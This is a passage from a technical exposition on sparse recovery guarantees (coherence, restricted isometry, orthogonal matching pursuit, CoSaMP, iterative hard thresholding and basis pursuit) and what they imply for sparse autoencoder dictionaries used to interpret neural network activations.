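For any k of 2 or more, both terms in the condition are at least μ, so a single overlap of 0.5 or higher violates it. The pair at cosine 0.9 therefore still limits the guarantee to k = 1.

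### What a failed certificate shows

Conditions like these are *certificates*, meaning that they guarantee recovery is possible when a dictionary meets them but don't rule it out otherwise. The random dictionary with one close pair is an extreme case. Coherence guarantees unique codes only for k = 1, but the dictionary almost surely has the maximal spark, 769, so exact activations have unique codes for up to 384 active features.

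If k is above the limit that the Welch bound sets for a dictionary's shape, every dictionary of that shape fails, so failure provides no information about a particular one. A 768-by-4,096 dictionary can't pass at k = 40, whether its directions are the network's true features or arbitrary vectors. When k is below the limit, the reason for failure can be more informative. If it is a close pair of directions, the strengths of those two features are hard to separate when the activation contains error. If it is many moderate overlaps, they may do little harm as long as their contributions usually cancel.

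Mendoza-Smith tested two related certificates on trained SAEs that restrict each direction to a fixed set of nonzero entries. The certificates depend on how much these sets overlap and how evenly each direction spreads its weight. For width 512 and 4,096 directions, the trained dictionaries failed both certificates at every setting tested. Mendoza-Smith nevertheless describes reconstruction as successful and concludes that the certificates are loose.

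At k = 64, OMP's reconstructions had an average error of 34 to 45% of the activation's length, depending on how many nonzero entries each direction had. The true codes were unknown, so the experiment could not show whether OMP had chosen the features that the network used.

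## Restricted isometry: guarantees from small groups of directions

Guarantees based on coherence add up overlaps as if interference could never cancel. *Restricted isometry* accounts for cancellation by measuring how small groups of directions combine. Candes and Tao (2004) introduced it in *Decoding by Linear Programming* to study when a receiver can recover a message after errors corrupt some of its entries, a problem in which the errors are the sparse code.

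The *restricted isometry constant* δₛ of a dictionary is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

holds for every code z with at most s nonzero entries. An isometry is a map that preserves lengths, and this one is restricted because only sparse codes count. A dictionary has the *restricted isometry property* when δₛ is small enough for the guarantee in question.

The constant can also be found from Gram matrices, the tables of inner products from the previous section. When the squared weights on a group of s directions sum to 1, the squared length of the weighted sum ranges from the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of the group's Gram matrix. So δₛ is the largest distance between 1 and any of these eigenvalues, over all groups of s directions.

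For any two directions of the triangle, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5, so δ₂ = 0.5. For all three, they are 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so δ₃ = 1. For the slightly tilted triangle, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0003, so δ₃ is about 0.9997. Unlike spark, the constant therefore detects directions that are almost dependent.

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no two codes with at most k active features give the same activation, for the same reason as under coherence. By the left-hand inequality, two such codes a distance t apart give activations at least t·√(1 − δ₂ₖ) apart, so errors grow by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − δ₂ₖ) from activations to codes.

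### One close pair is enough to break it

Coherence bounds δₛ from both sides. For the upper bound, Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues (2012) show in *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* that the Gershgorin argument of the previous section places every eigenvalue within (s − 1)μ of 1, so δₛ is at most (s − 1)μ. The ten directions in five dimensions reach this bound, with δ₂ = 1/3, δ₃ = 2/3 and δ₄ = 1.

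The lower bound comes from pairs. Two directions of length one with inner product c have a Gram matrix with 1 in both diagonal positions and c in the other two. Its eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, both at distance |c| from 1. Taking the largest such distance over all pairs gives

δ₂ = μ.

A code with two nonzero entries is also a code with at most s nonzero entries, for any s of 2 or more, so δₛ cannot be smaller than δ₂. Together the two bounds are

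μ ≤ δₛ ≤ (s − 1)μ.

Any limit on δₛ therefore also limits the overlap of every pair. For example, one guarantee for basis pursuit requires δ₂ₖ to be below √2 − 1 (about 0.414). A dictionary with one pair at cosine 0.42 fails this condition for every k, even if all its other directions are perpendicular to each other and to that pair.

Restricted isometry can thus hold despite many small overlaps, but not despite one large one. This matters for neural networks because features that co-occur can have very similar directions, as "December" and "Christmas" did in the Wikipedia experiment by Prieto and colleagues. One such pair brings δₛ close to 1 for every s. The guarantee then fails even for texts on unrelated subjects, such as football or contract law, unless one restricts it to the feature combinations that occur.

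### Uniqueness needs only the lower half

The proof of uniqueness used only the left-hand inequality, which prevents sparse codes from shrinking too much. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, therefore split the constant in two. The lower constant Lₛ is the furthest that any eigenvalue falls below 1, and the upper constant Uₛ is the furthest that any eigenvalue rises above 1. The usual δₛ is the larger of the two. They point out that uniqueness requires only L₂ₖ < 1, although researchers often call δ₂ₖ < 1 a necessary condition. L₂ₖ < 1 is equivalent to a spark above 2k.

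Suppose four directions in four dimensions all have inner product 0.5 with each other. Their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 (three times) and 2.5 (once), so δ₄ = 1.5 and the two-sided condition fails for k = 2. But L₄ is 0.5, so codes with two active features are unique and errors grow by a factor of at most 1.4. The largest eigenvalue is high because the four directions add up to a long vector, which doesn't make any two codes harder to tell apart.

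Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, include this lower version in their formal statement of the linear representation hypothesis. They postulate that a language model's true dictionary satisfies ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. The largest possible γ is √(1 − L₂ₖ) in the notation above.

The lower version still limits how close any two features can be, because the smaller eigenvalue of the closest pair's Gram matrix is 1 − μ. The postulate therefore implies that no overlap exceeds 1 − γ². With γ = 0.5, for example, no two features can have a cosine above 0.75. A smaller γ allows closer pairs but also lets errors grow by a factor of up to 1/γ.

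### Why random dictionaries need less width

Coherence can guarantee recovery only if the width grows as k². For random dictionaries, restricted isometry reduces the required width to the order of k log(n/k). Candes and Tao first analyze one group of columns and then extend the result to all groups.

For a fixed group of s columns with independent Gaussian entries, scaled so that each column has length close to 1, weighted sums almost always have lengths between about 1 − √(s/d) and 1 + √(s/d) when the vector of weights has length 1. The probability that some choice of these weights gives a length more than t beyond either limit is at most about e^(−dt²/2).

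The dictionary has at most (en/s)^s groups of s columns. The probability that at least one group fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. This sum is small if dt²/2 is well above s·ln(en/s), so for a fixed t the width d need only grow as s·log(n/s). Setting s = 2k gives the stated order.

The improvement comes from cancellation, because the eigenvalues depend on the signs of the inner products, which for random directions are positive about as often as negative. Extending the result from a typical group to every group adds only the logarithmic factor. Little further improvement is possible, because uniqueness for all codes with k active features requires a width of at least 2k.

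Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the law with a million features, 100 of them active at once, and give a width of about 920. The Welch bound implies that a coherence guarantee would need a width of at least 38,000. But the 920 figure is 100 × ln(10,000), which assumes that the constant multiplying k log(n/k) is 1. The law doesn't specify this constant, and the constants in proofs are much larger.

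### Eighty columns at width 768

For a random dictionary with d = 768 and n = 4,096, and codes with 40 active features, uniqueness depends on groups of 80 columns. For large random matrices, Candes and Tao give the extreme eigenvalues of a typical group of s columns as (1 − √(s/d))² and (1 + √(s/d))². With s = 80, √(s/d) is about 0.323, so the eigenvalues range from about 0.46 to about 1.75.

A typical group already puts δ₈₀ at 0.75 or more, well above the 0.414 in the basis pursuit condition. The constant depends on the worst of about 10¹⁷⁰ groups.

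Blanchard and colleagues derived bounds that hold for every group at once, with a probability that approaches 1 as the dictionary grows. For these dimensions, their formulas put all the eigenvalues between about 0.08 and 3.9. The lower constant L₈₀ is then at most 0.92, so every code with 40 active features is unique, and errors grow by a factor of at most about 3.6. In a random dictionary of this shape, coherence guarantees uniqueness for only two or three active features.

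The upper constant is much less favourable. Blanchard and colleagues also searched random matrices of width 200 and 400 for bad groups, and found that their bounds were at most 1.83 times the worst values they observed. If the same ratio applies at width 768, U₈₀ is above 1.5. The two-sided condition δ₈₀ < 1 would then fail, even though the dictionary's codes are unique and reasonably stable.

Part of the problem is the choice of scale. Multiplying every direction by 0.95 and dividing every strength by 0.95 leaves the activations unchanged but moves the typical group's eigenvalues to about 0.42 and 1.58, so their largest deviation from 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.58. In general, if the eigenvalues range from a to b, the best common scale gives a constant of (b − a)/(b + a).

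If a dictionary contains a close pair, no common scale can bring δₛ below μ. The pair's eigenvalues are 1 − μ and 1 + μ, for which the formula gives μ again.

Some guarantees don't depend on scale because they use only the ratio b/a. Foucart and Lai proved one for basis pursuit, which Blanchard and colleagues use, that requires a ratio below about 2.66 across all groups of 2k columns. The typical group of 80 columns has a ratio of 3.8, so this guarantee also fails at k = 40.

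### Proofs that certify almost nothing at real widths

Candes and Tao calculated how many active features their theorem allows in a Gaussian dictionary. When d is three quarters of n, it allows up to 0.00036n active features in the limit of large dictionaries. With d = 768 and n = 1,024, this comes to 0.37, so the theorem does not cover even one active feature.

They called their numerical bounds overly pessimistic, and their experiments support this. With d = 256 and n = 512, basis pursuit recovered every code they tried until about 17% of the entries (87 features) were active, while the theorem allows only 0.12 active features. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the theorem covers every possible code and the experiments drew the active features at random.

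Later work improved the constants, but the required width is still large. Blanchard and colleagues combined their sharper eigenvalue bounds with Foucart and Lai's condition and found that a restricted isometry proof for basis pursuit needs a width of at least 317k. At width 768 this allows k = 2, about the same as coherence allows for a random dictionary. The example with a million features and k = 100 needs a width of at least 31,700, so most of the apparent improvement from 38,000 to 920 disappears.

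The limit comes from the proof method rather than from the random dictionaries. A different proof, based on the geometry of high-dimensional polytopes, requires only 5.9k dimensions for k active features in the most favourable case, which would allow up to 130 active features at width 768.

Better estimates of the eigenvalues would not close this gap. When Blanchard and colleagues replaced their bounds with the worst values found by search, the number of active features the condition could cover rose by a factor of at most 2.5, to about six at width 768. *Improved Bounds on Restricted Isometry Constants for Gaussian Matrices* (Bah and Tanner, 2010) tightened the bounds by as much as 20%, but by only about 0.5 to 1% in the range that matters for recovery.

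Restricted isometry remains useful because it yields guarantees for many recovery methods, including guarantees for noisy activations. Its width law describes only how the required width grows, so checking whether a particular layer is wide enough requires putting its actual width and number of features into a bound with explicit constants.

### Checking a trained dictionary

Unlike coherence, δₛ is NP-hard to compute, as Tillmann and Pfetsch proved along with their result on spark. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof that even testing whether δₛ is below a given value is NP-hard. The proof starts with a matrix of whole numbers and scales down its entries so that the right-hand inequality holds. It then uses a δ so close to 1 that the matrix passes the test exactly when no s of its columns are linearly dependent.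 A fast test could therefore also be used to decide whether the matrix's spark exceeds s.

That proof uses values of δ extremely close to 1, but recovery guarantees need smaller values. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the result to every δ between 0 and 1, and to tests that need only be approximately correct. These are worst-case results, so a particular dictionary may still be easy to certify, for instance through its coherence when s is small. The 2017 paper left open how hard the problem is for a typical random matrix. Bah and Tanner reported in 2010 that the available algorithms for bounding the constants worked only up to a sparsity of about √d, which is roughly the limit for coherence-based guarantees too.

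Showing that δₛ is large is much easier than showing that it is small, since one bad group is enough. For a trained SAE, a researcher can compute all the pairwise overlaps, and the largest is a lower bound on δₛ for every s of 2 or more, but no comparably simple calculation can show that δ₈₀ is small.

Researchers can skip this check for random matrices because almost every draw has a small restricted isometry constant when the width is large enough. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) extends this result beyond Gaussian entries to many matrices with independent rows or independent columns. SAE training fits all the directions jointly to the same activations, so we have no reason to expect the learned dictionary to have independent rows or columns, and these theorems don't apply to it.

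Theorems about specially designed dictionaries don't fill the gap either. Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues reported in 2012 that proofs for explicit constructions reached only sparsities of order √d, with one exception that did slightly better. Minimising coherence is not enough to guarantee restricted isometry beyond that order. They describe a family of dictionaries that reach the Welch bound but contain linearly dependent groups of only about √(2d) columns, so δₛ is at least 1 once s reaches that size.

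## Greedy recovery: matching pursuit and its guarantees

Even if an activation has only one sparse code, we still need a way to find it. Trying every support is infeasible because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096. Greedy methods instead build the support one direction at a time, always adding the one that matches best. They are simple and fast, but the best match at any step may be an inactive feature.

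### Matching pursuit and the least-squares refit

*Matching pursuit* starts with a code of all zeros. It keeps a *residual*, the part of the activation that the code does not yet reproduce, which at first is the whole activation. It then repeats three operations:

1. Take the inner product of the residual with every direction in the dictionary.
2. Select the direction whose inner product is largest in absolute value.
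3. Add that inner product to the selected direction's strength, and subtract the same multiple of the direction from the residual.

Matching pursuit was introduced to signal processing in 1993, and Costa, Fel and colleagues later built an SAE that uses it as the encoder. If all the directions are perpendicular, each step finds one feature's strength exactly, and later steps don't change it. If the directions overlap, subtracting one changes the measured strengths of the others, so matching pursuit may have to select the same direction more than once.

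OMP replaces the third operation. After each selection, it recalculates the strengths of all the selected directions by least squares, choosing the strengths that leave the shortest possible residual. The new residual is perpendicular to every selected direction. Tropp points out that OMP therefore never selects the same direction twice, and that its residual must reach zero after at most d steps. The refit also affects the next selection. *Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit using the Restricted Isometry Property* (Davenport and Wakin, 2009) explains that OMP in effect removes from each remaining direction whatever the selected ones can already reproduce, and compares the activation with what is left of that direction.

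The refit corrects strengths, but it cannot undo a selection. Consider three directions in three dimensions:

D₁ = (1, 0, 0), D₂ = (0, 1, 0), D₃ = (0.57, 0.57, 0.6).

Suppose the features "December", "snow" and "Christmas" have directions D₁, D₂ and D₃. D₁ and D₂ are perpendicular, and D₃ has inner product 0.57 with each of them. A text about a snowy December that has nothing to do with Christmas activates the first two features at strength 1, so the activation is x = D₁ + D₂ = (1, 1, 0). The readings for December and snow are both 1, but the reading for Christmas is 0.57 + 0.57 ≈ 1.13, so OMP selects Christmas first.

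| Step | Direction selected | Code after the refit | Squared length of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 1 | D₃ | (0, 0, 1.13) | 0.72 |
| 2 | D₁ (tied with D₂) | (0.53, 0, 0.83) | 0.53 |
| 3 | D₂ | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |

After two steps, which should be enough for two active features, OMP returns a strong Christmas feature, a weaker December feature and no snow feature. After three steps, the code is exactly right and the strength of D₃ has dropped to zero.

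Matching pursuit makes the same three selections but does not refit, so after three steps its code is (0.36, 0.36, 1.13). It then keeps cycling through the three directions, and each cycle shrinks the residual to 0.64 of its previous size. After 30 steps the code is about (0.99, 0.99, 0.02), close to the true code, but matching pursuit never reaches it exactly.

The three directions are linearly independent, so the dictionary allows only one code for the activation, sparse or not. The error comes instead from comparing each direction with the activation separately, because D₃ is more similar to the sum of the two active directions than either of them is.

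### Tropp's exact recovery condition

Tropp found the condition that rules out such mistakes for a given support. Take any inactive direction and approximate it as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the active directions. The least-squares weights that do this must have absolute values that sum to less than 1, and the same must hold for every other inactive direction. In symbols, if A is the matrix of active directions, the *exact recovery condition* is

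‖(AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀDⱼ‖₁ < 1 for every inactive direction Dⱼ.

When it holds, OMP recovers every code on that support in k steps, whatever the strengths.

The proof follows the residual. As long as OMP has selected only active directions, the residual r is a weighted sum of active directions. The part of Dⱼ that is perpendicular to all the active directions adds nothing to its inner product with r. The other part is the least-squares approximation c₁A₁ + … + cₖAₖ, so the reading for Dⱼ is

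c₁⟨A₁, r⟩ + … + cₖ⟨Aₖ, r⟩.

The inactive direction's reading is at most |c₁| + … + |cₖ| times the largest active reading. If this sum of absolute weights is below 1, the inactive direction has a smaller reading than some active one, so the next selection is also correct. The refit then leaves the residual in the span of the active directions, and the argument applies again. Since OMP never repeats a direction, k correct selections recover the full support.

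The same reasoning shows how OMP can fail when this condition does not hold. Because the active directions are independent, some activation in their span gives each of them a reading of 1 or −1, with signs that match the weights c₁, …, cₖ. The inactive direction's reading is then |c₁| + … + |cₖ|. If this sum exceeds 1, the first selection is wrong. If it equals 1, there is a tie, which Tropp counts as a failure. After a wrong first selection, OMP cannot recover the right code within k steps, provided that codes with k active features are unique.

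In the three-direction example, the weights for D₃ are 0.57 and 0.57, which sum to 1.13, and D₁ + D₂ is the worst-case activation. OMP can still succeed with other strengths on the same support. With strengths 2 and 1, the readings are 2, 1 and 1.70, so OMP selects D₁, then D₂, and finishes correctly in two steps. For positive strengths, OMP makes the wrong first choice only if the weaker strength is more than about 77% of the stronger. If the strengths have opposite signs, their contributions to the reading for D₃ partly cancel, but an SAE with a ReLU cannot produce negative strengths.

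Checking the condition for one support takes a single matrix calculation, but there are too many supports to check them all. Tropp's cumulative coherence condition avoids these checks by requiring μ₁(k)/(1 − μ₁(k − 1)), an upper bound on every sum of weights, to be less than 1.

Recovery is guaranteed for typical supports larger than that worst-case bound allows, but not for supports as large as those in many SAEs. In a random dictionary with d = 768 and n = 4,096, a rough calculation indicates that the exact recovery condition holds for most supports up to about k = 20, far beyond the coherence guarantee. At k = 40, the weights for an average inactive direction sum to about 1.2, so practically every support fails the condition. For each support that fails, some combination of strengths makes OMP select an inactive direction at the first step, but such combinations are unusual because the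 signs of all 40 contributions have to align.

### A bound that covers every support

Davenport and Wakin derived the first guarantee for OMP from restricted isometry, proving that OMP recovers every code with k active features in k steps if δₖ₊₁ < 1/(3√k). The order is k + 1 because each comparison involves the k active directions and one inactive direction.

Their argument compares each reading with the strength that it should reflect. Suppose OMP has made only correct selections so far, and let v be the code of the active features it has yet to select. Removing the selected directions from the others leaves a dictionary whose own restricted isometry constant is at most δ/(1 − δ), where δ is short for δₖ₊₁. Every reading then differs from the corresponding entry of v by at most ‖v‖·δ/(1 − δ). Inactive features have entries of zero, so their readings cannot exceed that amount. Meanwhile,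 v has at most k nonzero entries, so its largest is at least ‖v‖/√k. An active direction therefore wins if

2δ/(1 − δ) < 1/√k,

which follows from the stated bound. The √k comes from the case of equal strengths. Interference depends on the length of the whole code, while each of k equal strengths is only 1/√k of that length.

Later proofs improved the constant. Mo and Shen (2012), in *A remark on the Restricted Isometry Property in Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, raised the threshold to 1/(√k + 1), and Mo (2015), in *A Sharp Restricted Isometry Constant Bound of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, raised it to its final value:

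δₖ₊₁ < 1/√(k + 1).

For 40 active features, the three thresholds are 0.053, 0.137 and 0.156.

This threshold cannot be improved further, because Mo constructed, for every k, a dictionary with a constant of exactly 1/√(k + 1) in which an inactive direction ties with all the active ones at the first step. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) report in *A Sharp Condition for Exact Support Recovery of Sparse Signals* that for k of 2 or more, such failures occur at every value of the constant from the threshold up to 1.

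Mo's directions vary in length, but an earlier example by Mo and Shen uses k perpendicular active directions and one inactive direction, all of length one. The inactive direction's inner product with each active direction is 1/k. If every active feature has strength 1, all k + 1 readings equal 1. The constant in this example is 1/√k, or 0.158 for k = 40, which is only slightly above the general threshold.

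At k = 40, the overlaps in this example are only 0.025, which is below the Welch bound for a 768-by-4,096 dictionary. If each were slightly larger, OMP would select the inactive direction over every active one. So an inactive feature can mislead OMP without closely resembling any active feature, as long as it overlaps slightly with all of them and the overlaps have the same sign.

### What the bound requires at 40 active features

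Since δ₄₁ is at least as large as the overlap between any two directions, the sharp bound fails for k = 40 whenever a pair overlaps by more than about 0.156. The largest overlap in a random 768-by-4,096 dictionary is about 0.2, so a single pair is usually enough to violate the bound.

Keeping every pair of columns apart would not be enough. For a typical group of 41 columns in a large random dictionary, the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is about (1 + √(41/d))², which stays below the bound of 1.156 only if the width d exceeds roughly 7,200. Rescaling all the columns by the best common factor, which doesn't change OMP's selections, lowers this to about 6,600. Both figures underestimate the required width, because the bound must hold for the worst group. At width 768, even typical groups meet the condition only up to about k = 12.

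The threshold on δ shrinks as 1/√k, and the width a random dictionary needs grows as 1/δ², so Davenport and Wakin get a required width of order k² log(n/k). This is roughly what coherence requires, though they checked by experiment that neither condition implies the other. A better proof could not reduce the required width to a multiple of k log n, because when the width d is below about k^1.5, most random dictionaries have some code with k active features that OMP cannot recover in k steps.

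The requirement is so demanding because it covers every code. Far less width is enough for one fixed code and a random dictionary drawn independently of it. Zhang (2010), in *Sparse Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit under RIP*, cites an analysis that gives this width as 2k ln(n − k), which is about 665 for 40 features out of 4,096. A trained SAE dictionary is not independent of the codes, since training adapts its directions to the codes that occur.

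OMP also recovers features more easily when their strengths differ, as the three-direction example showed. Davenport and Wakin proved that if each strength exceeds the next by a large enough factor, a constant below 1/3 guarantees that OMP finds the features in order of strength. With k = 40 and δ₄₁ = 0.2, that factor is about 8.2, so the strongest feature would have to be more than 10³⁵ times as strong as the weakest. The theorem explains why decaying strengths help, but it could not apply to 40 features in a real activation.

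### Activations with error

So far we have assumed that the activation is an exact sum of k directions. Almost no vector meets this assumption, because such sums occupy zero volume in the full space. Tropp therefore also compared OMP with the best approximation by k directions. If μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, OMP's residual after k steps is at most √(1 + 6k) times as long as the smallest possible one. For a 768-by-4,096 dictionary, the Welch bound rules out this condition for k above 10, and the factor at k = 10 is 7.8. The result limits the reconstruction error but does not ensure that OMP selects the right features.

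Wen and colleagues give conditions for selecting the right features despite error. They keep the sharp threshold on δₖ₊₁ and add a minimum strength. If the error has length at most ε, and OMP stops once its residual is no longer than ε, it finds the exact support provided that every active feature has a strength above

2ε/(1 − √(k + 1)·δₖ₊₁).

The denominator approaches zero as δₖ₊₁ approaches the threshold, so the guarantee allows almost no error when a dictionary barely meets the noiseless condition. For k = 40 and δ₄₁ = 0.1, every strength must be more than about 5.6 times the length of the error. If the 40 strengths are equal, each is about 16% of the activation's length, so the error can be at most about 3% of it. OMP's reconstruction errors in Mendoza-Smith's experiments were more than ten times this limit, though wrong selections may account for part of them.

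### Extra steps can repair a wrong selection

In the three-direction example, OMP was wrong after two steps and exactly right after three. *Exact Recovery of Sparse Signals Using Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Wang and Shim, 2012) explains why this happens in general. Suppose OMP has selected every direction in the true support along with some wrong ones, and all the selected directions are linearly independent. If the activation contains no error, the true code reproduces it exactly, and because the selected directions are independent, no other strengths on them do. The least-squares refit therefore returns the true code and gives every wrong direction a strength of zero.

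A wrong selection thus uses up a step, but it does not spoil the final code as long as OMP eventually finds every active feature. A constant threshold can therefore replace the one that shrinks with k. Zhang proved that 30k steps are enough whenever δ₃₁ₖ is at most 1/3. The guarantee covers every code with k active features, and the width a random dictionary needs grows only as k log n. Under the same condition, if the activation contains error, the recovered code differs from the true one by at most about 8.5 times the length of that error.

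Wang and Shim reduced the number of steps to 15.4k under the same threshold of 1/3, but for groups of 16.4k directions. Their main result is that as few as 2.8k steps can be enough, but this requires a constant of at most 0.00002, which means no two directions can overlap by more than that. By the Welch bound, a dictionary with twice as many directions as dimensions would need more than a billion dimensions to keep overlaps that small.

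The constants also matter at ordinary widths. With 40 active features, Zhang's theorem requires 1,200 steps and a condition on groups of 1,240 directions. In a layer of width 768, any 769 directions are linearly dependent, so the condition cannot hold. OMP would run out of independent directions after at most 768 steps, and its residual would then be zero for any activation, whether or not the code was right. At k = 40, typical groups in a random dictionary would need a width of about 52,000 to meet Zhang's condition, or about 27,000 for Wang and Shim's version, compared with 7,200 for the k-step bound. The linear growth gives a smaller required width than the k-step bound only for larger k, starting at about 160 active features for Wang and Shim's condition and about 310 for Zhang's.

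Extra steps can also make it harder to tell which features are active. When the activation contains error, the wrong directions generally keep small nonzero strengths, so the code after 30k steps can list up to 30 times as many features as are active. Zhang therefore guarantees that the code is close to the true one, but not that its support is correct. A researcher could discard the weak entries, and the error bound implies that some cutoff would remove only the wrong ones if every true strength is more than 17 times the length of the error. Wang and Shim also caution that too many steps make OMP worse at removing noise.

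### Methods that can drop a direction

OMP needs extra steps because it keeps every direction it selects. Some related methods maintain a list of k directions and revise it each round.

Needell and Tropp (2008) introduced *compressive sampling matching pursuit* (CoSaMP), which selects several directions at once. In each round, it finds the 2k directions with the largest readings, merges them with the k directions in the current code, and refits all of them by least squares. It then keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and updates the residual. CoSaMP can therefore remove a wrong direction in the round that added it or in a later one.

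*Iterative hard thresholding* does without the refit. Each round adds the readings of the residual to the current code and keeps the k largest entries:

z ← Hₖ(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)),

where Hₖ sets all but the k largest absolute values to zero. Starting from a zero code, the first round takes the k largest readings of the activation, much as a TopK encoder does when its probes equal its dictionary directions. Later rounds correct that first guess.

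The two methods give different results on the three-direction example. With k = 2, CoSaMP considers all three directions in the first round, refits their strengths to (1, 1, 0) and drops D₃, which gives the correct code. Iterative hard thresholding first keeps D₃ and one of the other two. The candidate strengths for D₁ and D₂ are equal in every round, and the one for D₃ is always larger, so the method never drops D₃. It converges to strengths of 0.83 for D₃ and 0.53 for one active feature, the same code that OMP produced after two steps.

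Both methods have guarantees with fixed thresholds. Needell and Tropp originally proved that if δ₄ₖ ≤ 0.1, each round of CoSaMP at least halves the error in the code until the error reaches a level set by the noise. *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing* (2008) proves a similar halving result for the simpler method. *Improved RIP-Based Bounds for Guaranteed Performance of two Compressed Sensing Algorithms* (Zhao and Luo, 2020) relaxed the thresholds to δ₄ₖ < 0.5102 for CoSaMP and δ₃ₖ < 0.618 for iterative hard thresholding. In the three-direction example, the constant for all three directions is 0.8, so neither guarantee applies, but CoSaMP still succeeds.

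The table below gives the width at which typical groups of columns in a random dictionary start to meet each condition. The conditions must hold for every group, so the required widths are larger.

| Method | Condition | Minimum width for k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| OMP, k steps | δₖ₊₁ < 1/√(k + 1) | about 7,200 |
| OMP, 30k steps | δ₃₁ₖ ≤ 1/3 | about 52,000 |
| OMP, 15.4k steps | δ₁₆.₄ₖ ≤ 1/3 | about 27,000 |
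| CoSaMP | δ₄ₖ < 0.5102 | about 3,100 |
| Iterative hard thresholding | δ₃ₖ < 0.618 | about 1,600 |

Iterative hard thresholding has the lowest minimum width even though it failed on the example, so the ranking reflects what researchers have proved and not how well the methods perform. The minimum width is proportional to k for both CoSaMP and iterative hard thresholding. A width of 768 allows at most 10 active features for CoSaMP and 18 for iterative hard thresholding.

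## Convex relaxation compared with greedy selection

Unlike greedy methods, basis pursuit considers every direction at once. It finds the exact code with the smallest ℓ1 norm:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x.

Minimising the number of active features under the same constraint is NP-hard. Basis pursuit is a *convex relaxation* of this problem that replaces the count with the ℓ1 norm. Because the relaxed problem is convex, a code that no small change can improve is the best code overall, and a standard linear programming solver can find it.

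On the snowy December text, where OMP wrongly selected the Christmas feature first, basis pursuit returns the right code because no other code reproduces the activation exactly.

### Why an ℓ1 penalty produces zeros

Suppose only feature 1 of the triangle is active, with strength 2. Because the three directions sum to zero, the codes that reconstruct this activation exactly are (2 − s, −s, −s) for any number s. Minimizing the sum of absolute values gives s = 0, which is the true code (2, 0, 0). Minimizing the sum of squares instead gives s = 2/3, and the resulting code (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) has all three features active.

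Penalising the sum of squares favours many small entries because each adds very little to the penalty. Reducing an entry from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum of squares by only 0.01, but lowers the sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm, by 0.1. The ℓ1 norm falls in proportion to the reduction, however small the entry already is, so minimising it favours removing a weak entry completely if the other entries can replace its contribution while adding less to the norm than the removal subtracts.

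Real activations contain error, so reproducing them exactly makes little sense. The *lasso* trades reconstruction against the penalty:

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

This is the ℓ1 SAE's training loss for one activation, but with the dictionary fixed and the code free to take any value instead of coming from an encoder. A closely related version minimises ‖z‖₁ among codes whose reconstruction lies within a distance η of the activation. If the directions are perpendicular, the lasso moves each reading towards zero by λ/2 and sets any reading smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero. *Bayesian Masking* (2015) points out that this shrinkage removes irrelevant features but also biases the strengths of the relevant ones.

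### The null space property

Two different codes give the same activation exactly when their difference is a *null vector* of the dictionary D, meaning a nonzero v with Dv = 0. Basis pursuit recovers the true code if adding any null vector to it increases the ℓ1 norm.

A dictionary has the *null space property* of order k if, for every null vector v and every set S of at most k features,

‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_R‖₁,

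where v_S contains the entries of v in S and v_R contains the rest. In other words, no k entries of a null vector hold half or more of its total absolute value. *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered* (2019) contrasts this property with coherence and restricted isometry, which are only sufficient. Basis pursuit recovers every code with at most k active features if and only if the dictionary has the null space property of order k.

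To see why the property is sufficient, let the true code z have support S, and let R be the remaining indices. Every other code that produces the same activation equals z + v for some nonzero null vector v. Adding v can lower the ℓ₁ norm of the entries in S by at most ‖v_S‖₁, and it raises the norm of the entries in R, where z is zero, by exactly ‖v_R‖₁. The property guarantees that ‖v_R‖₁ is larger than ‖v_S‖₁, so every other such code has a larger ℓ₁ norm than z.

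The property is also necessary. If some null vector v violates it on S and the true code is v_S, then −v_R gives the same activation, because Dv = 0, and its ℓ1 norm is the same or lower. Basis pursuit is therefore not guaranteed to return v_S.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition that null vectors are unlikely to concentrate on k entries when k is much smaller than n. In a random dictionary with 4,096 directions, the 40 largest entries of a typical null vector make up only about 4% of the sum of its absolute values. But the null space property must hold for every null vector, including the most concentrated one, and Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that checking this is NP-hard too.

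### The sharp restricted isometry bound

Restricted isometry implies the null space property when its constant is small enough. After a series of improvements on the threshold of √2 − 1, Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, proved that basis pursuit recovers every code with k active features if

δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

Their main tool is a lemma that applies even to vectors with many nonzero entries. If no entry exceeds α in absolute value and the absolute values sum to at most kα, the vector is a weighted average of vectors that each have at most k nonzero entries, none larger than α in absolute value.

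The bound follows from the lemma. Suppose a null vector violates the null space property. Let h contain its k largest entries in absolute value and w the rest. The absolute values in w sum to no more than those in h, and none exceeds the average absolute value of h's k entries. By the lemma, w is a weighted average of vectors uᵢ, each with at most k nonzero entries and a length no greater than that of h.

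Since Dh = −Dw, the inner product of Dh with Duᵢ averages −‖Dh‖². Let q = √2 − 1. Expanding the squares then shows that

‖D(h + quᵢ)‖² and ‖D(q²h − quᵢ)‖²

have the same average. Both codes have at most 2k nonzero entries, but h + quᵢ is much longer than q²h − quᵢ. For their activations to be equally long on average, the dictionary has to distort lengths considerably. In the case that needs the least distortion, each uᵢ is as long as h, and the restricted isometry inequalities give

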